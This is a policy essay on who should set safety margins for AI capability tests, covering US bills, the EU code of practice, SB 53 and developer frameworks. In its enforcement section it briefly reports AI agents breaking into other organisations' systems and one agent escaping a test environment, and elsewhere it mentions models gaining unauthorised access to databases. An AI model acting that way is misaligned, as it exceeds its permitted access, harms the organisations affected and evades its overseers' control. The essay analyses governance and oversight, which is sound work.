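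Under the bill, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms but cannot lower the compute thresholds. If developers could reach the same ability with half the computation, the threshold should fall to 5 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary could not lower it. A similar rule that let the agency narrow a capability margin but never widen it would prevent the correction that matters most for safety.

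Another clause in the bill might cover the margin itself. Large developers must publish frameworks that identify the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days, covering each item the bill lists, and review them every year. The Under Secretary could plausibly require developers to add a margin and explain its width. The bill gives less support for letting the Under Secretary set the width, since it refers to thresholds that the developer uses. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

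The new office would have few resources. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary, with no authorised budget and no special power to hire experts. An earlier draft gave most of the office's tasks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, and authorised $100 million a year for three years. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar concern about a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under that plan, a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. Similarly, an agency setting a margin without enough testers would have to rely on developers' own reports of their elicitation gains.

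Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would have an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write "clear, transparent, measurable" safety standards and update them regularly (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). An independent auditor would have to confirm that a model meets them before release. Her framework doesn't mention a capability margin, but an auditor deciding whether a model meets a measurable standard would need to know how far to trust the test score. Federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

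Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes combining fixed numbers with agency discretion. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and exceed certain revenue or spending levels, and an agency would review these criteria at least once a year. It adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The framework would allow rulemaking to keep guidance current, with safeguards against "overbroad discretion". One option would let the agency act only on a list of specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

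Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, puts the key numbers in the text. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These are thresholds of harm, so someone would still have to decide which test results imply that a model could cause that harm.

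*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessment, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit involves a safety margin in time. Amodei proposes that the law make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's own margin is less than a quarter of the shortest one its chief executive recommends for everyone. A company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, which is a good reason to let a public body set the number for the whole industry.

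These proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the body that is supposed to oversee it. An agency setting a margin would face this risk because the largest developers would supply most of its data and could afford to submit the longest comments. They might also welcome a wide margin if the duties hurt smaller rivals more. But capture is a risk under the alternatives too, and letting developers choose the margin would openly give them the control that critics fear they would gain through capture. An agency's public data and reasons would at least let outsiders check its work.

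### Limits on the regulator's discretion

Legislators who dislike delegation often worry that an agency will use its power over thresholds to regulate things they never intended. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at LawAI, addressed this worry in comments on the draft report of California's expert working group. They discussed thresholds for AI laws, mainly those based on training compute, but their suggestions also apply to safety margins. They name three obstacles to keeping a threshold up to date: agencies may overreach, companies may face unpredictable changes, and the agency may lack the capacity to do the job well.

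They recommend preventing overreach with a purpose clause, which states what future updates may and may not do. Their example limits updates to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase a particular risk. For a margin, the clause could limit k to the capability that better elicitation is likely to reveal within a year. An agency that widened the margin because it disliked open-weight models, for example, would then lose in court.

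Companies also want to know that the number won't change suddenly. Arnold and Bernardo suggest reviews at predictable intervals, fixed procedures, notice, and limits on the size of each update. Suppose the law lets each update raise k by at most half. Starting from k = 3, the agency could raise it to 4.5, which would start duties at 8.9 hours. If testers then recorded a gain of 6, the agency would need another update to cover it, and some dangerous models could escape the duties in the meantime. Tighter limits make planning easier for developers but leave more of the risk with everyone else. A law could reduce that risk with an exception for emergencies, and Arnold and Bernardo want the updater to be able to act quickly between scheduled reviews.

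Supporters of delegation answer concerns about capacity by proposing that the law name a competent body to update the number and give it the money, data and outside experts it needs. The FRONTIER Act names such a body but neglects its funding. With only a handful of frontier labs, this need not be expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, at this scale, a government assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

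Arnold and Bernardo also suggest letting some developers apply for exemptions, which would suit a margin particularly well. If a model first scores 15 hours and a year of serious elicitation raises the score only to 22.5, the agency could release its developer from the duties without changing the margin for anyone else. The chance of an exemption would give developers a reason to elicit their models thoroughly and report the results, if the agency could check them.

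The worry about discretion is strongest where the agency has to judge risk as a whole. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a system in which government controls the pace of AI according to its assessment of each company's risk. It finds this ideal if government does it well, but less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence" because risk assessment is subjective. Calculating the margin from recorded gains by a published method leaves less room for abuse, but it also makes less use of the agency's expertise, which is one reason to delegate.

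There is still no agreed method for estimating how much capability a test has missed, and giving the job to an agency does not create one. An agency can, however, adopt a provisional number, require developers to report what later elicitation finds, and revise the number as results come in. The FRONTIER Act takes another approach, requiring the largest developers it covers to hire a licensed private verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary, who could call on expert panels, would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. Verifiers would therefore devise the ways to measure missed capability, but the Under Secretary would still need staff who could recognise a bad method.

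## The case for codes and technical standards that are revised on a schedule

Most of the people who could devise a method for estimating missed capability work for developers, testing companies and universities. These people help draft codes and technical standards, which the drafters can revise on a fixed schedule without a new law or a full rulemaking.

The fullest example so far is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Nine independent experts led the chapter's drafting, including Markus Anderljung, who had co-written Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reports that the whole code had drawn nearly 430 submissions by the first draft, and that hundreds of people from industry, academia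 and civil society took part.

A code can also include detail that would be out of place in a statute. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act contains no such protocol. Under the code, a developer must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare with human performance. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Few legislators would want to debate that number or amend a law to raise it.

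One document can also serve several jurisdictions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body published a method for calculating margins, those developers would have to address it, though not adopt it, without any change to the statute. With a shared method, a developer wouldn't have to defend k = 2 to one government and k = 3 to another using the same tests.

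### How the code requires a margin without setting its width

The margin is in Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A developer first defines tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also use other information, such as risk estimates. At least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In the 40-hour example, a developer might set tiers at 10 and 40 hours.

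In its acceptance criteria, the developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that approach is sound. It might require only ordinary safeguards for a model below 40 hours and stricter ones for a model at 40 hours or more.

When the developer applies these criteria, it has to include a "safety margin". The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

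- The source of the risk may change, for instance because the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers elicited too little. The code also mentions how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or switches them off.

If the risk is unacceptable once the developer has included the margin, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from going ahead until it has dealt with the problem.

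The code therefore requires a margin and lists what it must cover, but lets the developer choose its width. If a model scores 16 hours, a developer using k = 2 treats it as a 32-hour model and releases it with ordinary safeguards, while a developer using k = 3 treats it as a 48-hour model and has to add stricter safeguards first. Each could say that its margin is appropriate. The reference to past accuracy does give the AI Office some basis for challenging a margin, since a developer whose earlier models tripled their scores after testing would struggle to justify k = 2.

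The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, through best practice or something more advanced. Best practice means what developers of these models accept as best. If every leading developer used k = 1.5, each could argue that 1.5 was appropriate even if recorded gains were larger. A developer could also argue that a wide margin was not "necessary". The US Supreme Court read "requisite" in the Clean Air Act in a similar way, ruling out limits stricter than health required. However, the code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data are not yet sufficient to assess fully.

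The third item in the list goes beyond a capability margin, because safeguards can fail even when a test has measured a model's ability perfectly. If one number covers everything, a developer might argue that its filters are so reliable that a total factor of 1.5 is enough, without telling the AI Office how much extra ability it expects better elicitation to find. The AI Office could avoid this by asking developers to state the allowance for missed capability separately.

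### Whether earlier drafts were more specific

The first draft required developers to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity and to use "best-in-class" elicitation to avoid underestimating a model. Its measures on risk assessment and mitigation did not mention a margin. The drafters were still asking what the tiers should be and whether a consensus on them was forming.

Measure 10.10 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for a "considerable safety margin" when developers used test results to decide which safeguards a model needed. The margin had to account for possible under-elicitation, improvements after deployment and general uncertainty in the evidence. A separate measure required a margin of safety when a developer argued that its safeguards would reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level. The second draft thus had one margin for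 capabilities that tests might miss and another for safeguards that might fail, and the final code combined them.

"Considerable" is stronger than "appropriate", but neither of the first two drafts gave a figure for the margin. The second draft proposed numerical targets for many other things. For the most serious risks, each company was to spend, on average, 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on its largest project outside safety. Companies were also to repeat all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier every six months.

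These targets were dropped. *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, from the digital-policy project CADE, reports that the Commission noted the lack of formal performance indicators but considered the code's reporting commitments adequate for now. The 75% target was crude, since a company can spend many hours on elicitation and do it badly, but it would have discouraged token efforts.

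The second draft also called for tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" across developers where possible. Measure 4.1 of the final code requires only that tiers be measurable. If one company measures hours and another measures the percentage of tasks completed, the AI Office can't easily tell which has the wider margin. Losing the common scale probably matters more than losing the word "considerable".

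### What signing the code changes

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether the developer follows the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. These are real incentives to sign, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models,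 Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The AI Office can challenge a margin even if the developer has signed the code. The developer has to send the office a report on each model, normally by release, that details the margins and the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. The office could compare the report with those from other companies and ask why this margin is narrower. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls such technical discussions the office's "first tool of choice".

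If discussions fail, the AI Office can request more information or test the model. It can also commission independent evaluations, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Suppose its testers get a score of 48 hours from a model that the developer scored at 16 hours and released with k = 2. The margin was too narrow, and the office could require stronger safeguards, ask the developer to withdraw the model or impose a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover. Because the code is voluntary, a fine would have to be based on the Act. The office would need to show that choosing such a narrow margin breached the developer's legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

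The office has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not mention margins, though external evaluation can reveal that a margin is too narrow.

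The early cases have also raised doubts about when the Act applies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent had escaped from a test environment. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the AI Office could enforce a margin only after a model is released, even though Measure 4.2 also covers development.

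Competition could also weaken a margin. Some developers' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which address whether a company may proceed with more capable models because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Without that restriction, a company could set a wide margin and then abandon it when a rival deployed a potentially unsafe model.

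### Revision every two years, and faster changes in between

The experts who led the drafting wanted regular updates, for example every two years, so that developers could plan for them. They proposed a lighter process than the original nine months of work, but still with outside experts. They also wanted continuous guidance from the AI Office and the option of emergency updates that take effect immediately, "only in very rare and exceptional cases".

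The Commission accepted part of this. It says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, with the first review due by mid-2027, and may propose a streamlined process. The Commission will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it, but it has not committed to emergency updates that take effect at once. A signatory can also withdraw at any time. If the 2027 review added a minimum of k = 3, a developer that preferred 2 could decline to sign, though it would then have to defend its choice under the Act without the benefits of the code.

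The Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" (quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*). A minimum margin in a code with that status would depend less on who had signed it.

The margin can change faster than the code. Signatories have to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They also have to update a report if they have reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for instance because testing methods have improved materially. If a developer uses k = 3 and someone then records a gain of 5 on a similar model, the developer has to reconsider k before the next review of the code.

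This division of work is sensible because experts can revisit the method every two years while developers apply it to new data every few months. It would work better if the code contained a method for setting the margin. The AI Office could supply one through guidance, without amending the code. For example, it could publish the elicitation gains it has seen and ask any developer with a narrower margin to explain why.

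That would take people who follow the research closely. The drafters warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, because staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. The office has since gained some outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

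### How a technical standard could state a number

The first draft described the code as a bridge until Europe has harmonised standards for general-purpose AI. The Commission requests a harmonised standard from a European standards organisation, usually CEN or its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. A committee of experts from national standards bodies writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a developer who follows the standard is presumed to have complied.

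Such a standard could require developers to multiply a model's measured score by 3, or by the largest gain recorded on a comparable model in the past year if that was higher. It could also specify which tools the model gets during the test, how much computation it may use and how many attempts count.

The presumption gives developers a strong incentive to adopt the number, but it also makes a wrong number more dangerous. If the standard sets k = 3 and someone records a gain of 5, developers can keep relying on 3 until the committee revises the standard or the Commission withdraws the reference. Using a formula instead of a fixed number would reduce this problem, as it would in a statute. No such standard is close to ready. The Commission's original request for standards under the AI Act covered high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not general-purpose models,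 and even that work has run late.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is the natural author of such a standard in the United States. It writes guidance and measurement methods but does not regulate AI developers, so a margin in one of its documents would be voluntary unless a law, regulation or contract made it binding. Its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, covers testing for dangerous capabilities but leaves developers to decide how much risk is unacceptable. Publishing a standard way to measure elicitation gains would be a smaller step for NIST than choosing k, and any later decision-maker could use the results.

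Under American law, revising a standard usually doesn't change the federal regulations that refer to it, because each reference covers only the edition that the agency approved. If a standards body raised k from 3 to 5 in a new edition, the regulation would still require 3 until the agency amended it. The agency could instead write the number into the regulation and use the standard only for the test method, which should change less often.

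### Private assessors and their criteria

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, would have the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Each organisation would submit a plan for the Attorney General's approval, explaining how it would audit developers and address risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The private organisations would thus write the criteria, presumably including any margin. The federal FRONTIER Act uses a similar design for its licensed verifiers.

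Developers could shop around for a lenient assessor. If one assessor applies k = 3 and another applies k = 1.5, a developer that wants to release a model soon has a reason to hire the second. A shared standard would prevent this, as would a minimum margin set by the official who approves the plans.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with a state agency, follow rules on independence and face public complaints about misconduct. It set no capability threshold or margin, so auditors would have to take those from whichever law required the audit. Registration can help exclude dishonest auditors, but honest ones would still need to know how wide the margin should be.

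### Objections to leaving the margin to committees

Companies can pay staff to attend committee meetings for years, while few universities or campaign groups can. Companies also know the most about elicitation, so excluding them would remove the expertise that is the reason for using a committee. The EU code dealt with this by having independent experts write the drafts while companies commented. Outside comments still led to changes. The second draft dropped a rule that a developer's report on a model had to match the one it used internally, after respondents called the rule onerous and warned that it could lead company lawyers to restrict research into risks. That was a reasonable argument, but the change also made it easier for a company to give the AI Office a different account from the one it gives its own managers.

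Committees that work by consensus can be slow, and they may settle on the narrowest margin that every member will accept. The EU code was due on 1 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late. It was still faster than most legislation, partly because the independent experts could settle the wording without a vote among companies or national delegations. Harmonised standards do need such votes, so they are poorly suited to setting a margin that may have to change within months.

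Access is another problem because standards organisations usually sell their documents, so a researcher might have to pay to find out which margin a company claims to follow. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require free access to harmonised standards. The EU code is free to read, but the public may not see the margin each developer reports to the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

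Accountability is weaker for the code than for the Act's thresholds. The European Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's amendments to the thresholds, but neither has a similar veto over the code, which took effect as a compliance tool once the Commission and a board of member-state representatives had found it adequate. This weaker accountability is easier to defend for a testing method than for a judgement about acceptable danger. A committee of experts is well placed to estimate how many past models a given margin would have covered, but it has no special authority to decide how many misses are acceptable. The Commission could make that decision publicly and ask the committee to work out the margin that follows from it.

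## The case for letting developers set the margin and disclose it

The case for letting developers set the margin starts with what they know about their own models. Their engineers know which prompts and tools bring the most out of a model, and they usually see an improvement before anyone else does. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies would have to learn about these elicitation gains from the developers. In return for choosing the margin, a developer has to publish its choice and the reasons for it.

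A single k for the whole industry also works poorly if some companies test more thoroughly than others. Suppose later elicitation raises a careful company's scores by a factor of only 1.3, but raises a careless competitor's by a factor of 4. With k = 3 for both, the careful company's duties start at 13.3 hours, although it could safely wait until 30.8. The careless company can release a model that scores 11 hours without taking on any duties, even though later elicitation would raise that score to 44, above the 40-hour threshold. If each company matched k to its own record, the careful one would earn a narrower margin by testing well.

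### Four questions about who should fill in the details

The fullest version of this argument comes from Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*. They ask how much detail belongs in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards, and offer four questions for deciding who should supply it:

- How much expertise and information does each body have, compared with the others?
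- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that for each body?
- Do the body's incentives match the purpose of the rule? A standards body that industry dominates may neglect harm to outsiders, for instance.
- Can a higher body oversee the one that does the work, and take the job back if necessary?

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to developer frameworks and conclude that legislators, regulators and standards bodies are all poorly placed to specify what the frameworks should contain. Most of the expertise is inside the companies, which have private information about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. The details may also need to change faster than any of the three usually acts. They therefore argue that the law should require a framework and describe its purpose and main parts, at least as specifically as the voluntary commitments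 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, while regulators concentrate on overseeing what the companies write.

They reach the same conclusion about testing, which they call more art than science, and say elicitation is especially hard to specify from outside. The best technique can differ greatly between models, so a developer's own staff are uniquely placed to find it. The chapter covers thresholds and tests, but this point applies even more directly to a margin, which is an estimate of what elicitation missed.

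Developers are not among the bodies compared using the four questions, and they would do badly on the one about incentives. They get the job because nobody else can do it yet. Schuett and colleagues do not defend self-regulation. They want regulators to have investigative powers, to be able to correct bad practices, and perhaps to have staff permanently in developers' offices. They also suggest requiring developers to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) before release.

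On reporting, by contrast, they favor having regulators specify now, in some detail, what companies must disclose, because it is fairly clear what information governments need and companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Applied to a margin, their advice would let the developer choose k but have the government decide what the developer must disclose about it.

### Which assumptions have changed since 2024

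Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice, and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them fails:

1. The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are immature.
3. Frontier developers are best placed to improve those practices.
4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
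6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The first has weakened for cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify*, a paper by writers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, GovAI and elsewhere, reports that models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Rule-writers can now draw on real incidents, although the models are still changing quickly. The fifth has weakened in Europe, where the AI Office can now demand information and test models itself. It has changed less in the United States, where the FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator without authorising a budget for it.

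Testing is still immature. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The gap between private and public incentives may even have become clearer. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. It argued that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. In making that argument, Anthropic conceded that competition limits what a developer will promise by itself.

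Developers still have the best access to frontier models, so the third assumption still largely holds. The seventh holds for the few large companies at the frontier, but may not hold for smaller companies that later cross the same compute thresholds.

The sixth assumption is the most doubtful for a margin. To check whether k = 2 is wide enough, a regulator needs the same record of past elicitation gains that it would need to choose k, although it may well find it easier to criticise a safety case than to write one. With that record from several developers, it could choose the number itself. American nuclear regulation started that way, with detailed rules, and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. But Schuett and colleagues point out that the nuclear regulators began with more expertise than industry because the military had developed the technology.

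### The rise and fall of Anthropic's numerical buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a buffer of 6× in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic also planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months. A model that fell just short of the warning level would therefore face another test at 4×, with a factor of 1.5 left in the buffer.

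This margin was measured in training compute, and it mainly covered growth between one test and the next. To use it, Anthropic had to predict how a model trained with six times the effective compute would score, and it didn't know how to do that reliably. In an October 2024 review of the first year, included in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

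Anthropic replaced the number that month. According to the policy's changelog, the science was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Testers now had to match the effort that attackers would probably make, and to estimate informally how larger models and new research would change the results. Anthropic also dropped a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation, and it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept this approach, letting the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

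Anthropic's reason for the change is a good argument against having written 6× into a statute in 2023. But Anthropic could discover, and report, that its tests fell short of a 6× buffer, while it is much harder for anyone to show that a model was not "sufficiently far away", the phrase that replaced the number.

The February 2026 rewrite went further, calling for "strong arguments" about safety without setting a numerical margin. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, can be triggered early. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Because expected progress counts, the duties can start before anyone sees the acceleration, which works like a margin of time, though with no stated length. The threshold also covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers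 at up to five times their cost. That factor of five is part of the threshold's definition and doesn't allow for ability that tests missed.

### What current frameworks say about margins

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but doesn't say how wide those margins are. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, applying its safeguards for high biological capability. Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

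If a model counts as over the threshold unless the developer can rule that out, the width of the margin depends on the developer's uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 16 hours and the threshold is 40. A developer that thinks better elicitation could triple the score can't rule out crossing the threshold, so the duties apply, but a developer that expects a doubling at most can rule it out. How cautious the rule is therefore depends on who estimates the largest plausible gain. OpenAI's framework also describes what the company has done in the past without committing it to do the same every time.

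Anthropic has found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 without deciding that the threshold required it. A law could copy this by starting lighter duties, such as extra reporting, well below the threshold and heavier ones closer to it. False alarms would then be less burdensome, which would make a wide margin easier to justify.

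Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit early-warning system of the three. For each of its main capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", the company sets an "alert threshold" that comes "marginally earlier". The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The framework calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer" but gives no figure for it. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

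After an alert, Google DeepMind first works out how close the model is to the critical level and then writes a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but an alert does not automatically trigger the full set. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, Google disclosed in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

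The framework also has "tracked capability levels", which come with lighter safeguards. These are separate thresholds for less severe harms, so they don't provide a margin for errors in testing the critical ones.

Google DeepMind gives a reason to vary the margin by type of risk. Other people may try much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than the company's testers do, so its evaluations need to be conservative. But it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google itself to use its models for AI research, so for that risk it can also look at how much they are already speeding up its own work. On that reasoning, k could be close to 1 for AI research and much larger for biological weapons. The exception for AI research seems sound as long as Google measures the effect on its own work and nobody finds a much better way to use a stolen model.

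### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A framework must set out the developer's capability thresholds, how it chooses safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, the response to safety incidents and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

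When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer's explanation of how it assesses its thresholds ought to include its margin, but the statute doesn't require it to state how wide the margin is, and a sentence about "appropriate safety margins" might be enough to comply.

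Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could try to redact its elicitation gains as trade secrets, but that claim would be more plausible for the techniques that produced a gain than for the fact that a score tripled.

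Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $15 million. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

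This arrangement penalises developers for stating a precise margin unless the law also requires them to state one. A developer that publishes k = 3 and uses 2 has clearly broken its framework, whereas one that publishes "appropriate safety margins" and uses 2 probably has not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, similarly complains that the sections on safeguards give little detail on how much assurance is necessary and so don't commit OpenAI to much.

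Companies also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI wrote its Governance Framework to meet baseline legal requirements and uses the older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate document. A margin stated only in the voluntary document would be outside the framework that the Attorney General can enforce, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply.

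*Trust but Verify* argues for starting with disclosure. Governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments can use what companies disclose under SB 53 to write better rules later. This approach suits the safety margin because the main obstacle to choosing k is the lack of data on elicitation gains. But a law will produce that data only by chance unless it requires developers to report those gains.

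The verification half is less developed. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also treats how much detail frameworks need as an open question. Of these issues, the last matters most for the margin, because if the state accepts vague frameworks in the first years, later ones will probably be vague too.

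### What a useful disclosure would contain

The proposal by Barnett and Thiergart that developers declare and justify their testing assumptions is a good model for disclosing a margin. For a model with a 40-hour threshold, a developer might publish something like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Width | k = 3, so duties start at 13.3 hours |
| Elicitation methods and effort | Four engineers for six weeks, using a version of the model without safety training and up to 100 attempts per task |
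| Past gains | Twelve-month gains on six earlier models: 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9 |
| Reason for the width | Covers the largest recorded gain, and assumes that attackers cannot fine-tune the model |
| Changes | Raised from 2.5 to 3 on 1 March after the gain of 2.9; testing of the current model began on 10 April |

An outsider could find several weaknesses in this example. Six models are a small sample, the margin is only slightly wider than the largest gain, and the reason for that width fails if someone steals the model and fine-tunes it. The outsider could not have made any of these criticisms if the developer had published only the number, or only the word "appropriate".

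A gain means little without a record of the effort behind each test, because a developer could make its past gains look small by putting little effort into the second test. If it spent six weeks on the first test and two days on the second, a gain of 1.1 would be almost no evidence of what a determined attacker would find.

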